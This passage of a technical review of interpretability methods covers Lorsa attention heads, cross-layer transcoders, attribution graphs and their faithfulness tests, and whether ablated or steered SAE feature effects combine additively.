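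He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They replaced the attention heads in a layer with Lorsa, a substitute made of thousands of small heads that each read and write a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace a layer's 12 original heads, and 64 are active on each token. Copying works with one dimension per head, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the dimensions available for computing scores, so they kept the full number and let groups of heads share it. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads were spread over several of the original heads.

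Some Lorsa heads are easy to describe. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", one head responds to a first number between 27 and 43, another to a last digit from 4 to 6, and a third to a last digit from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Each head adds its output to the residual stream linearly, but its activation depends on a softmax pattern.

According to the release notes for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, an open-source interpretability package, the group behind Lorsa combined it with transcoders in February 2026 to build "Complete Replacement Models", which substitute sparse components for both the attention layers and the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool that draws circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query-key feature pairs that contribute most to each attention node.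 Neither announcement gives an error rate for the replaced layers, so a user can't tell how much of the original attention a graph captures and would need to confirm a suggested pair by changing those features in Qwen itself.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids this difficulty by working on the original model, so its results don't depend on the accuracy of a substitute. It combines the activations with the W_QK matrices to find low-dimensional signals that make a head attend from one token to another. However, it has no ready-made dictionary of features for interpreting these signals.

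## Attribution graphs and the tests of their linear edges

An attribution graph combines the steps described so far into a map of one prediction. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and attention copies information between tokens with its pattern held fixed, so the graph does not show why the heads attend where they do. Its edges are linear by design and apply to a single prompt. Experiments are needed to test whether the original model responds to changes as the edges predict.

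### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as an ordinary transcoder feature does, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

W_dec(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_dec(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

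where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k. The training objective penalizes the squared error at all layers together, plus a measure of how active the features are.

This design avoids duplicate features. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information from earlier layers becomes a smaller share of the stream unless the model keeps amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, whereas a CLT can represent all the rounds with one.

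The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

These errors matter when the CLT replaces every MLP at once, because mistakes in early layers distort the inputs to later ones. The fully replaced 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the paper's own tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives about 50% for general text.

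To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and at each layer and token they add a constant equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's estimate.

Every activation and output now matches the original exactly. This would be true even of an untrained CLT, because the added constants would supply whatever the features missed.

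The graph has four kinds of node: the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the added constants (called error nodes) and the likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

a_s · Σ_ℓ d_sℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_sℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the last layer before t. J_ℓ is the Jacobian of the residual stream from layer ℓ at the source's token to the target's layer and token. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with stop-gradients, which make the software treat chosen quantities as constants when it takes derivatives. They apply them to the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. Information can then travel only through residual connections and the heads' OV matrices, and J_ℓ is a sum over all such routes.

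For example, suppose feature s has activation 2 and affects feature t only through one attention head, which puts a weight of 0.4 on the token of s. Feature s has two decoder vectors. After multiplication by the head's OV matrix, their dot products with the encoder of t are 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 0.75. Ignoring normalization, the edge is 2 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. The edges into t add up to its pre-activation, so the features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model.

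#### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another through paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, the pruned graph has 55 nodes, or 236 with a looser cutoff.

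Influence ranks nodes but does not predict effects. Because it uses absolute values, inputs of +5 and −5 to the same node both rank as important even though they cancel.

#### What a sum of edges rules out

Since each pre-activation is a sum, a feature can't combine its inputs in arbitrary ways. For example, a feature that is active whenever two numbers add up to 5 has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each number contributes separately, the pre-activations for these two problems add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four numbers. So if the first two pre-activations are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be as well, and the feature also fires on a sum other than 5.

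Addition therefore needs an intermediate step, which the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows as features that work like entries in an addition table. For example, the feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for 9 should likewise give 92, as if Haiku had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that only the last digit would change, but it did not reliably predict the new digit.

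### How fixed normalization distorts a prediction

A fixed denominator causes errors that are easy to calculate. A residual stream vector with two perpendicular components of lengths 3 and 4 has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 turns the components into 0.6 and 0.8. (RMSNorm divides by a constant multiple of the length, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The table shows what later layers receive when someone changes the first component.

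| Change to the first component | First component, real model | First component, denominator fixed | Second component, real model | Second component, denominator fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (3) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Doubled (6) | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Removed (0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reversed (−3) | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Multiplied by −5 (−15) | −0.97 | −3.00 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

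Doubling the component raises its normalized value by 0.23, but the fixed denominator predicts a rise of 0.60. It also predicts no change in the other component's normalized value, which falls by almost a third. Reversing the component's sign causes no error in this example because the vector's length stays the same.

A single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so removing it should barely change the denominator. The error becomes serious when researchers change many features together or push one far beyond its normal range, and they often do both. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed whole groups of features. One group in an acronym prompt had little effect until they multiplied its activations by −5.

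### Tests on the original model

An ablation inside the local replacement model can't test the graph, because the graph describes that model and so agrees with it by definition. *DifFRACT* (2026), which draws similar graphs for an image generator, makes this point and performs its ablations in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also perform ablations in the original model, holding the attention patterns fixed.

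#### Ablating one feature and measuring another

For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, recorded how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation, and compared these changes with the influence scores from the matrix B. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72. Its square is 0.52, so the ranking by influence accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking by actual effect. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than the direct edges alone did, and much better than guessing that the most active features matter most.

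So graphs are quite good at identifying which features matter. However, a rank correlation would be just as high if every effect were ten times larger than predicted. The test also ignores the signs of effects, because influence is unsigned, and it can't detect effects that work by changing where heads attend.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's contribution over a range of three layers and clamped the MLP outputs in that range to values computed in advance. Suppose that, in a graph, feature A excites B and B excites C. Within the clamped range, A's effect on B comes from the same decoder vectors, encoder vector and attention weights as the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the real test is whether C also changes. The figure of 0.72 mixes direct effects with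 indirect ones, such as A's effect on C through B.

*DifFRACT* ran a related test on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], with 86 target features, and found agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found. This suggests that the result isn't specific to one company's language models, though the limits of the design remain.

#### Perturbing both models and comparing their states

A more demanding test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way at one token, let the features respond, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. They used three kinds of perturbation: along a feature's encoder vector, in a random direction, and by changing an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic.

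One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, no scaling of the prediction can bring the error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the predicted change was about the right size and nearly all of the error was in its direction. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, because both models carry the original perturbation forward in the residual stream.

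The errors compound over further layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, and the predicted size can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are the cause. This fits the table above, since the original model rescales a growing vector at every layer and the local replacement model doesn't.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLPs' outputs more accurately, but they did slightly worse in direction and substantially worse in size. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error than CLTs one layer after the push, but in the largest dictionaries the per-layer transcoders' errors grew slightly faster after that. More accurate outputs evidently don't guarantee more accurate responses to change. Similarly, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the Jacobians of transcoders match those of MLPs poorly.

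The many case studies in which interventions worked as expected used less demanding tests, so they conflict less with these results than they seem to. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed a group of related features at once, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and checked whether other groups of features moved in the expected direction. They acknowledge that a faithful graph should predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other. By that standard, they found that predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream.

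### What the graph scores measure

Researchers more often report two scores that don't require interventions. Both measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.

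The share of influence that passes through error nodes grows with the length of the path. If features and tokens supply 90% of every node's input, the completeness score is 0.9, but five steps back only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence is still free of error nodes.

Newer transcoders have not changed these scores much. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base that keep the 360 strongest features per token from all layers combined, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can use more of them. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for training CLTs and tested it on two smaller models.

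| Transcoder | Model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT | 18-layer research model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer | 18-layer research model | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, older CLT recipe (JumpReLU) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, new recipe | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Draye and colleagues, *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

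The first two rows come from graphs of a single example prompt, and the next two are averages over 100 prompts. The models and prompts differ between studies, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

The scores can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the Qwen3 comparison, the older recipe had the worst reconstruction of four methods but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that high score to the recipe's larger number of active features, 452 per token, which gives influence more routes around the error nodes.

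Path length has an even larger effect. In the first two rows of the table, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), so they explain about the same amount at each step. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.60 for the CLT and 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to their actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Most of the CLT's advantage could therefore come from its shorter paths. Shorter paths are an improvement if the CLT merges duplicate steps, but not if it leaves out steps that the model takes.

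Results on neurons are another reason for caution. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from the strongest MLP neurons on each token. At practical levels of sparsity, these graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, even though corrected neurons had replaced the MLP more faithfully than the transcoders. They also found that neuron features make up at least 40% of the graph nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders they tested.

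The basic limitation of both scores is that they describe the replacement model. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output perfectly by the wrong method would leave no error and score 1 on both. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case in which a transcoder uses the wrong method. The original network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one independently. A transcoder can copy this network exactly with two ReLU features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. When trained on random lists, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features.

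Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When it appeared 5% of the time, the transcoder learned a single feature for the whole list, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The original network processes this list like any other.

A simplified version of the memorized feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. On the memorized list it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the third number falls to 0.5, the original network returns (1, 1, 0.5), but this feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An attribution graph for the memorized list would have no error node, but it would show the first output depending on all three inputs, when in the original network it depends only on the first.

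Adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorized feature in this toy network, though some other features stayed slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. When a model spreads a feature over several neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains many small effects that a good explanation should leave out.

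Olah notes that ordinary transcoders replace the model one step at a time, and that each step has to reproduce the true state of the residual stream. This safeguard limits how far their method can depart from the model's. It is weaker for a CLT, because a CLT's features can write to later layers without using anything the layers in between have computed.

### Steps that a CLT skips

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a case where the CLT may misrepresent the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces them all with features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But in the per-layer graph the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark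 features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of this mutual reinforcement, so it is misleading if the original model works this way.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. In a small network built to compute a logical function in several steps, the trained CLT replaced the multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that gave the same results.

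An even smaller example shows why this can help. Let a, b and c be features that are either off (0) or on (1). The first layer computes e = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is on when a and b are both on. The second layer computes f = ReLU(e + c − 1), which is on when e and c are both on. When all three inputs are on, a faithful CLT needs two active features, one to write e and one to write f.

When a, b and c are all on, a shortcut needs only one active feature. ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is on only in that case, and it can write e to the first layer's output and f to the second's. Another feature, ReLU(a + b − c − 1), writes e when a and b are on but c is off. Together, the two features reproduce the network exactly on all eight input combinations.

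The shortcut also incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on each feature's activation multiplied by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, and for small values it is roughly proportional to this product. The relative penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2 for the faithful version and √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for the shortcut.

A graph of the shortcut has no edge from e to f, so it predicts that removing e when all inputs are on would leave f unchanged. In the real network, f drops from 1 to 0. The shortcut can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if a and b are off and c has strength 2, the real network gives f = 1 but the shortcut gives f = 0.

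Zhuo and colleagues' CLT shows a pattern consistent with this argument. On average, it activates 13.8 features in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, but only 0.9 in the last layer, where earlier features write part of the output. They give the same explanation, that features in early layers can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. However, a CLT that correctly merged duplicate features would also show this pattern.

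There are several reasonable replies. Someone who only wants to predict outputs may not care about a skipped step, as long as the shortcut also works on new inputs. A CLT can memorize every case for a network with three inputs, but a language model has far too many cases, so a CLT may have to learn the intermediate steps. The ICML paper found that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behavior, but no one knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the per-layer explanation could be the wrong one.

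Penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately during training might help. The shortcut in the example would then incur a penalty of 2, the same as the faithful version. Training would no longer favor the shortcut, but it wouldn't favor the faithful version either. Ablating the intermediate feature e in the original model is a more direct check. If f disappears too, the missing edge is a mistake.

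### Error nodes and absent features

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so every explanation that reaches one stops there, which in some graphs happens almost immediately. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware, writing the request in scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The prompt was unlike most of the CLT's training text, which may explain the failure. But unusual prompts are often the ones that safety researchers most want to understand.

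Errors also vary across layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a CLT with the same number of active features in each layer left over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with 5% to 12% in the first few. Allowing more active features in the harder layers lowered their error by less than two percentage points.

Error nodes can also make the effect measured in a test differ from the edge's weight. The local replacement model treats the error as a constant, but in the original model the error may depend on the feature that the researcher is changing. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to a later feature's input through the CLT and another 1 through the part that the CLT failed to reconstruct. The graph gives the edge a weight of 2, but removing everything the feature represents from the original model would lower the later feature's input by 3.

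Features that are off can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the rest of a question and −5 from a feature for a famous person. Its pre-activation is −2, so it is off. Without the famous-person feature, its pre-activation would be +3 and the model might decline to answer. The −5 effect on the pre-activation is exactly linear and may be the main reason the model answers, but the graph omits it because graphs normally include only active features.

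Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in either. This works when a researcher already has a suitable comparison. They have no general method for finding the important features among tens of millions of inactive ones, but they suggest looking for those that would switch on after a single ablation.

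Reading the fixed weights directly doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers discard many weights as interference when the two features are never active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the weight between them is the reason they are never active together.

### Checks against known and published circuits

An attribution graph is easier to judge when researchers already know part of the model's mechanism. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT for the same model and found many relevant features without the earlier study's laborious experiments.

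The features gave a less clear account than the neurons did. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributes only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. This could be the kind of substitution that Olah describes, but Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured only their direct effects on the output. Either choice could make a general mechanism look fragmented.

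*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested a more famous result. Graphs in a companion study to *Circuit Tracing* had suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Features for "rabbit" were active on the line break before a line ending in that word, and an intervention changed the ending only when applied at that line break. Across 25 poems, injecting features for a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

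Jacopin tried the intervention on seven combinations of small open models and open CLTs. In each combination, it worked at only one position, which was at or next to the last token before the rhyme and never at the line break. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations. In a further test, the models wrote whole lines after an intervention at the line break. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

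This doesn't directly contradict the Haiku result. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, without an attribution graph, and could have missed features that represent a plan. The models were also much smaller, and one test suggests that they don't plan at the line break. In that test, which used no transcoder, Jacopin replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen did find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale.

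The experiments also show that an intervention's effect depends heavily on choices that a graph doesn't determine. The best intervention strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the seven combinations. In one combination, replacing one injected feature with another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The original study doesn't report the strength it used, so its result is much better evidence for where the effect occurs than for the effect's predicted size.

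## Whether the effects of several features add up

Most of the experiments described so far change one thing at a time. But explanations of a model usually involve several features at once, as do many attempts to change its behavior. Both rely on adding up separately measured effects.

The effects of several features may not add up, even if the response to each feature alone is a straight line. For example, the product ab changes linearly with either feature while the other stays fixed, but changing both together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. Farnik and colleagues varied one feature per curve, so every curve they measured could be perfectly straight even if the MLP contained such products.

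### Removing features in many combinations

Ma and colleagues test additivity directly. On each prompt, they take the 16 SAE features with the highest activations at one layer and token position. They subtract the contributions of some of these features (each feature's activation times its decoder direction), leave everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error, and run the remaining layers. Then they record one number, such as how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one.

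They do this for 384 random subsets per prompt, fit simple models to 256 of the results and test them on the other 128. The first-order model has a constant and one effect per feature. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of features. The additivity residual is the share of variance that the best first-order model leaves unexplained.

For two features A and B, the departure from additivity is the interaction

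g(both) − g(only A) − g(only B) + g(neither)

where g is the response with those features kept. With more features, this quantity depends on which others are present, so one takes its average. If all subsets are equally likely, each pair adds its squared average interaction, divided by 16, to the unexplained variance. (Larger groups add similar terms with larger divisors.)

The small neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) activates only when both features are present, so its interaction is 1 and the unexplained variance is 1/16. The total variance of its output is 3/16, so the residual is again (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3.

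| How A and B combine | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| They act only together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Each cancels the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

A residual of one third is large, because it can mean that neither feature has any effect alone. The residual also depends on how often the test keeps each feature. If it keeps each one three quarters of the time, the residual falls to 1/7 for features that act only together and rises to 3/5 for features that can replace each other.

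#### Mostly small residuals

Ma and colleagues ran the test in 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, and the median residual was above zero in all of them. This is unsurprising by itself, because almost any nonlinearity after the chosen layer produces some interaction. To check the method, they replaced the model's response with a linear readout of the altered activation, and the residual dropped to zero up to rounding error.

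The sizes of the residuals are more informative. The table gives the median residuals over 1,000 prompts at one fairly late layer of each of the three main models.

| Behavior | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
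| Naming who receives something | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

At these layers, adding up the individual effects explains between 92% and 98% of the variance, which is higher than one might expect given the saturated attention and poorly fitting MLPs.

The design makes the task easier in some ways, though. All 16 features sit at the same token position, so the test misses most products between a query feature at one position and a key feature at another. The features are also the most active ones, which may not be the ones that matter for the behavior, and a feature with no effect can't interact with anything. Finally, the residual tends to grow with the number of features. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20, and an attribution graph can contain far more than 20.

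The residual also depends on the size of the change. Subtracting only half of each contribution lowered it in eight of nine settings. A smooth function behaves this way because halving every change halves the individual effects but quarters the pairwise interactions. The residual compares squares, so it should fall to about a quarter of its original value.

#### SAE features against mixtures of them

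A low residual might be due to the later layers alone, in which case any way of dividing up the activation would give an equally low one. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them, produced by a random rotation. The mixtures span the same directions and have the same sum, differing only in how that sum is divided.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218 for the SAE features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. For number comparison in the same model, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656.

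This is good evidence that the choice of units matters, but at least two possible explanations have little to do with how SAE features combine. First, if only one of the 16 features affects the behavior, an on/off test of the SAE features will be additive however nonlinear the response to that feature's strength is. A rotation spreads the feature over all 16 mixtures, so its nonlinearity shows up as interactions among them. Second, the mixtures lead to stranger activations. Keeping some and removing others can leave a feature at, say, 140% or −30% of its original strength, whereas the SAE test leaves it at 100% or 0%.

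#### What pairs add

Many purposes only require knowing which combinations of features have the largest effects. Ma and colleagues measure how well a model ranks combinations by its rank fidelity, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual responses on subsets they hadn't used for fitting. Over the 18 settings, rank fidelity averaged 0.9782 for the first-order model and 0.9959 for the pairwise model, which did better in every setting. When the researchers replaced the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms, ordering errors were higher than with the first-order model in all 18 settings, so the pairwise model's gain isn't simply due to having more coefficients.

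The first-order model's rank fidelity of 0.978 is high enough for a rough ordering, but including pairwise interactions matters more for finding the single best combination. On average, the subset chosen using the first-order model fell short of the best tested subset by 2.7% of the full range of responses, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model.

Interactions between pairs of features typically accounted for most of what the individual effects missed, often 60% to 90%, though only 28% for number comparison in Gemma-3 4B. The exact residuals after adding pairs are uncertain, because the pairwise model has 137 coefficients fit to only 256 results, and the typical residual still changed by about 21% when the number of results rose from 224 to 256. With 160 results, the pairwise model ranked subsets better than the first-order model in only 9 of the 18 settings, so using pairs requires a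 fair number of measurements for every prompt.

Averages over ordinary combinations can also miss a few parts that depend strongly on each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows the hydra effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who receives something. The effects of separately removing eleven attention heads (the ones that copy the right name and their backups) added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together changed the output by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the effects were approximately additive. Testing only the random set would not have revealed the backup heads, and testing a random sample of SAE features could be just as misleading.

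#### Less computation, fewer interactions

The effects of removing several features generally add up less well when the features are removed at earlier layers. Ma and colleagues compared early and late layers for three behaviors in three models, and the residual was lower at the late layer in eight of the nine cases.

| Model and behavior | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, repeating a name | 0.177 | 0.020 |
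| Mistral-7B, recalling a fact | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-3 4B, naming who receives something | 0.226 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, repeating a name | 0.200 | 0.256 |

The rotated mixtures showed the same decline in eight of nine cases, so part of the decline comes from the model rather than the SAEs. After a late layer, fewer nonlinear steps remain in which features could interact. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, where almost no computation remains, the residual for repeating a name was 0.0007.

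This qualifies the good results above, which come from layers at least halfway through the model. For a feature in an early layer, the sum of individual effects may leave a quarter of the variance unexplained. The last row of the table is an unexplained exception, and number comparison in Llama is also irregular (0.32 at layer 8, 0.06 at layer 21 and 0.21 at layer 27).

#### Reconstruction quality is a poor guide

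Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that feature effects did not add up better in the SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately. On individual prompts, the first-order model got the direction of a change wrong slightly less often where reconstruction was worse (correlations between −0.01 and −0.11) and more often where the additivity residual was larger (correlations between 0.27 and 0.43).

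The first result is easier to understand given that the test leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. An SAE can therefore miss a large part of the activation without scoring worse, as long as the part it captures splits into features whose effects add up. The second result is partly due to how the measures are defined, since the residual and the sign errors both measure how badly the same first-order model predicts the same responses.

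### Adding directions instead of removing them

Researchers also use features to steer a model, adding a direction to the residual stream to push it toward some behavior. The effects of several features added up much less well in steering.

Ma and colleagues took 16 SAE directions from *CorrSteer* (2025), a method that picks features whose activity while the model generates an answer correlates with success on the task. They added each direction to a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, between layers 12 and 30, at a fixed published strength. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test.

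| Prediction from | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

The individual effects explained only about 36% of the variance. Adding the effects of pairs of features raised this to 61%, but the remaining 39% was still far more than the individual effects alone left unexplained in the removal tests.

The results behind these totals vary widely by subject. The first-order residual was 0.22 for engineering questions and 0.92 for chemistry. The pairwise model predicted new combinations worse than the first-order model in five of the fourteen subjects, including law and mathematics, which suggests that it was fitting noise. The overall figure is also not very precise. In a smaller sample of combinations, the same 16 directions gave a residual of 0.78 instead of 0.64. With only 6 of the directions, the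 residual was 0.26.

The two experiments differ in more than whether they removed or added features, so they don't establish that removing features is additive and adding them isn't. The removals all happened at one layer, whereas the steering experiment added directions at 16 different layers, so an early direction changed what the layers between it and a later one computed. The removal experiment also measured a score, which can change by any amount, while the steering experiment measured only whether each answer was correct. Suppose the correct option is 1.5 points behind and each of two directions raises it by exactly 1 point. Neither changes the answer alone, but together they do. The residual for correctness is then one third, although the effects on the score add up perfectly. Averaging over 1,400 questions reduces this effect but probably doesn't eliminate it, and each subject had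 only 100 questions.

A fair comparison would remove and add features at the same layer and on the same prompts, make changes of equal size, and measure the response with the same score. Until someone runs this comparison, we can't attribute the gap between 0.02–0.08 and 0.64 to steering alone.

#### Other experiments on combined steering

Independent evidence suggests that steering directions combine badly in practice. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of similes, and added up to four at once to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each trait became weaker as they added more vectors, including when they summed the vectors or put each in a different layer. They also tried averaging the vectors, but this dilutes each one and would weaken the traits even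 in a linear model.

The traits could weaken even if the effects add up. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that independently extracted vectors often overlap. The vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so pushing toward one partly undoes the other. This would happen even in a perfectly linear model, where the effects would add up exactly once each vector's effect on the other trait was counted. Subbiah and colleagues scored how well the text expressed the traits, not how far it departed from a sum of separate effects, so their experiment can't show whether the traits weakened because the vectors overlap or because their effects don't add up.

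### Pushing a model away from its usual states

A plausible reason why the effects of steering several features don't add up is that steering produces residual stream activations that ordinary text never does. A linear approximation made at one point need not hold at another.

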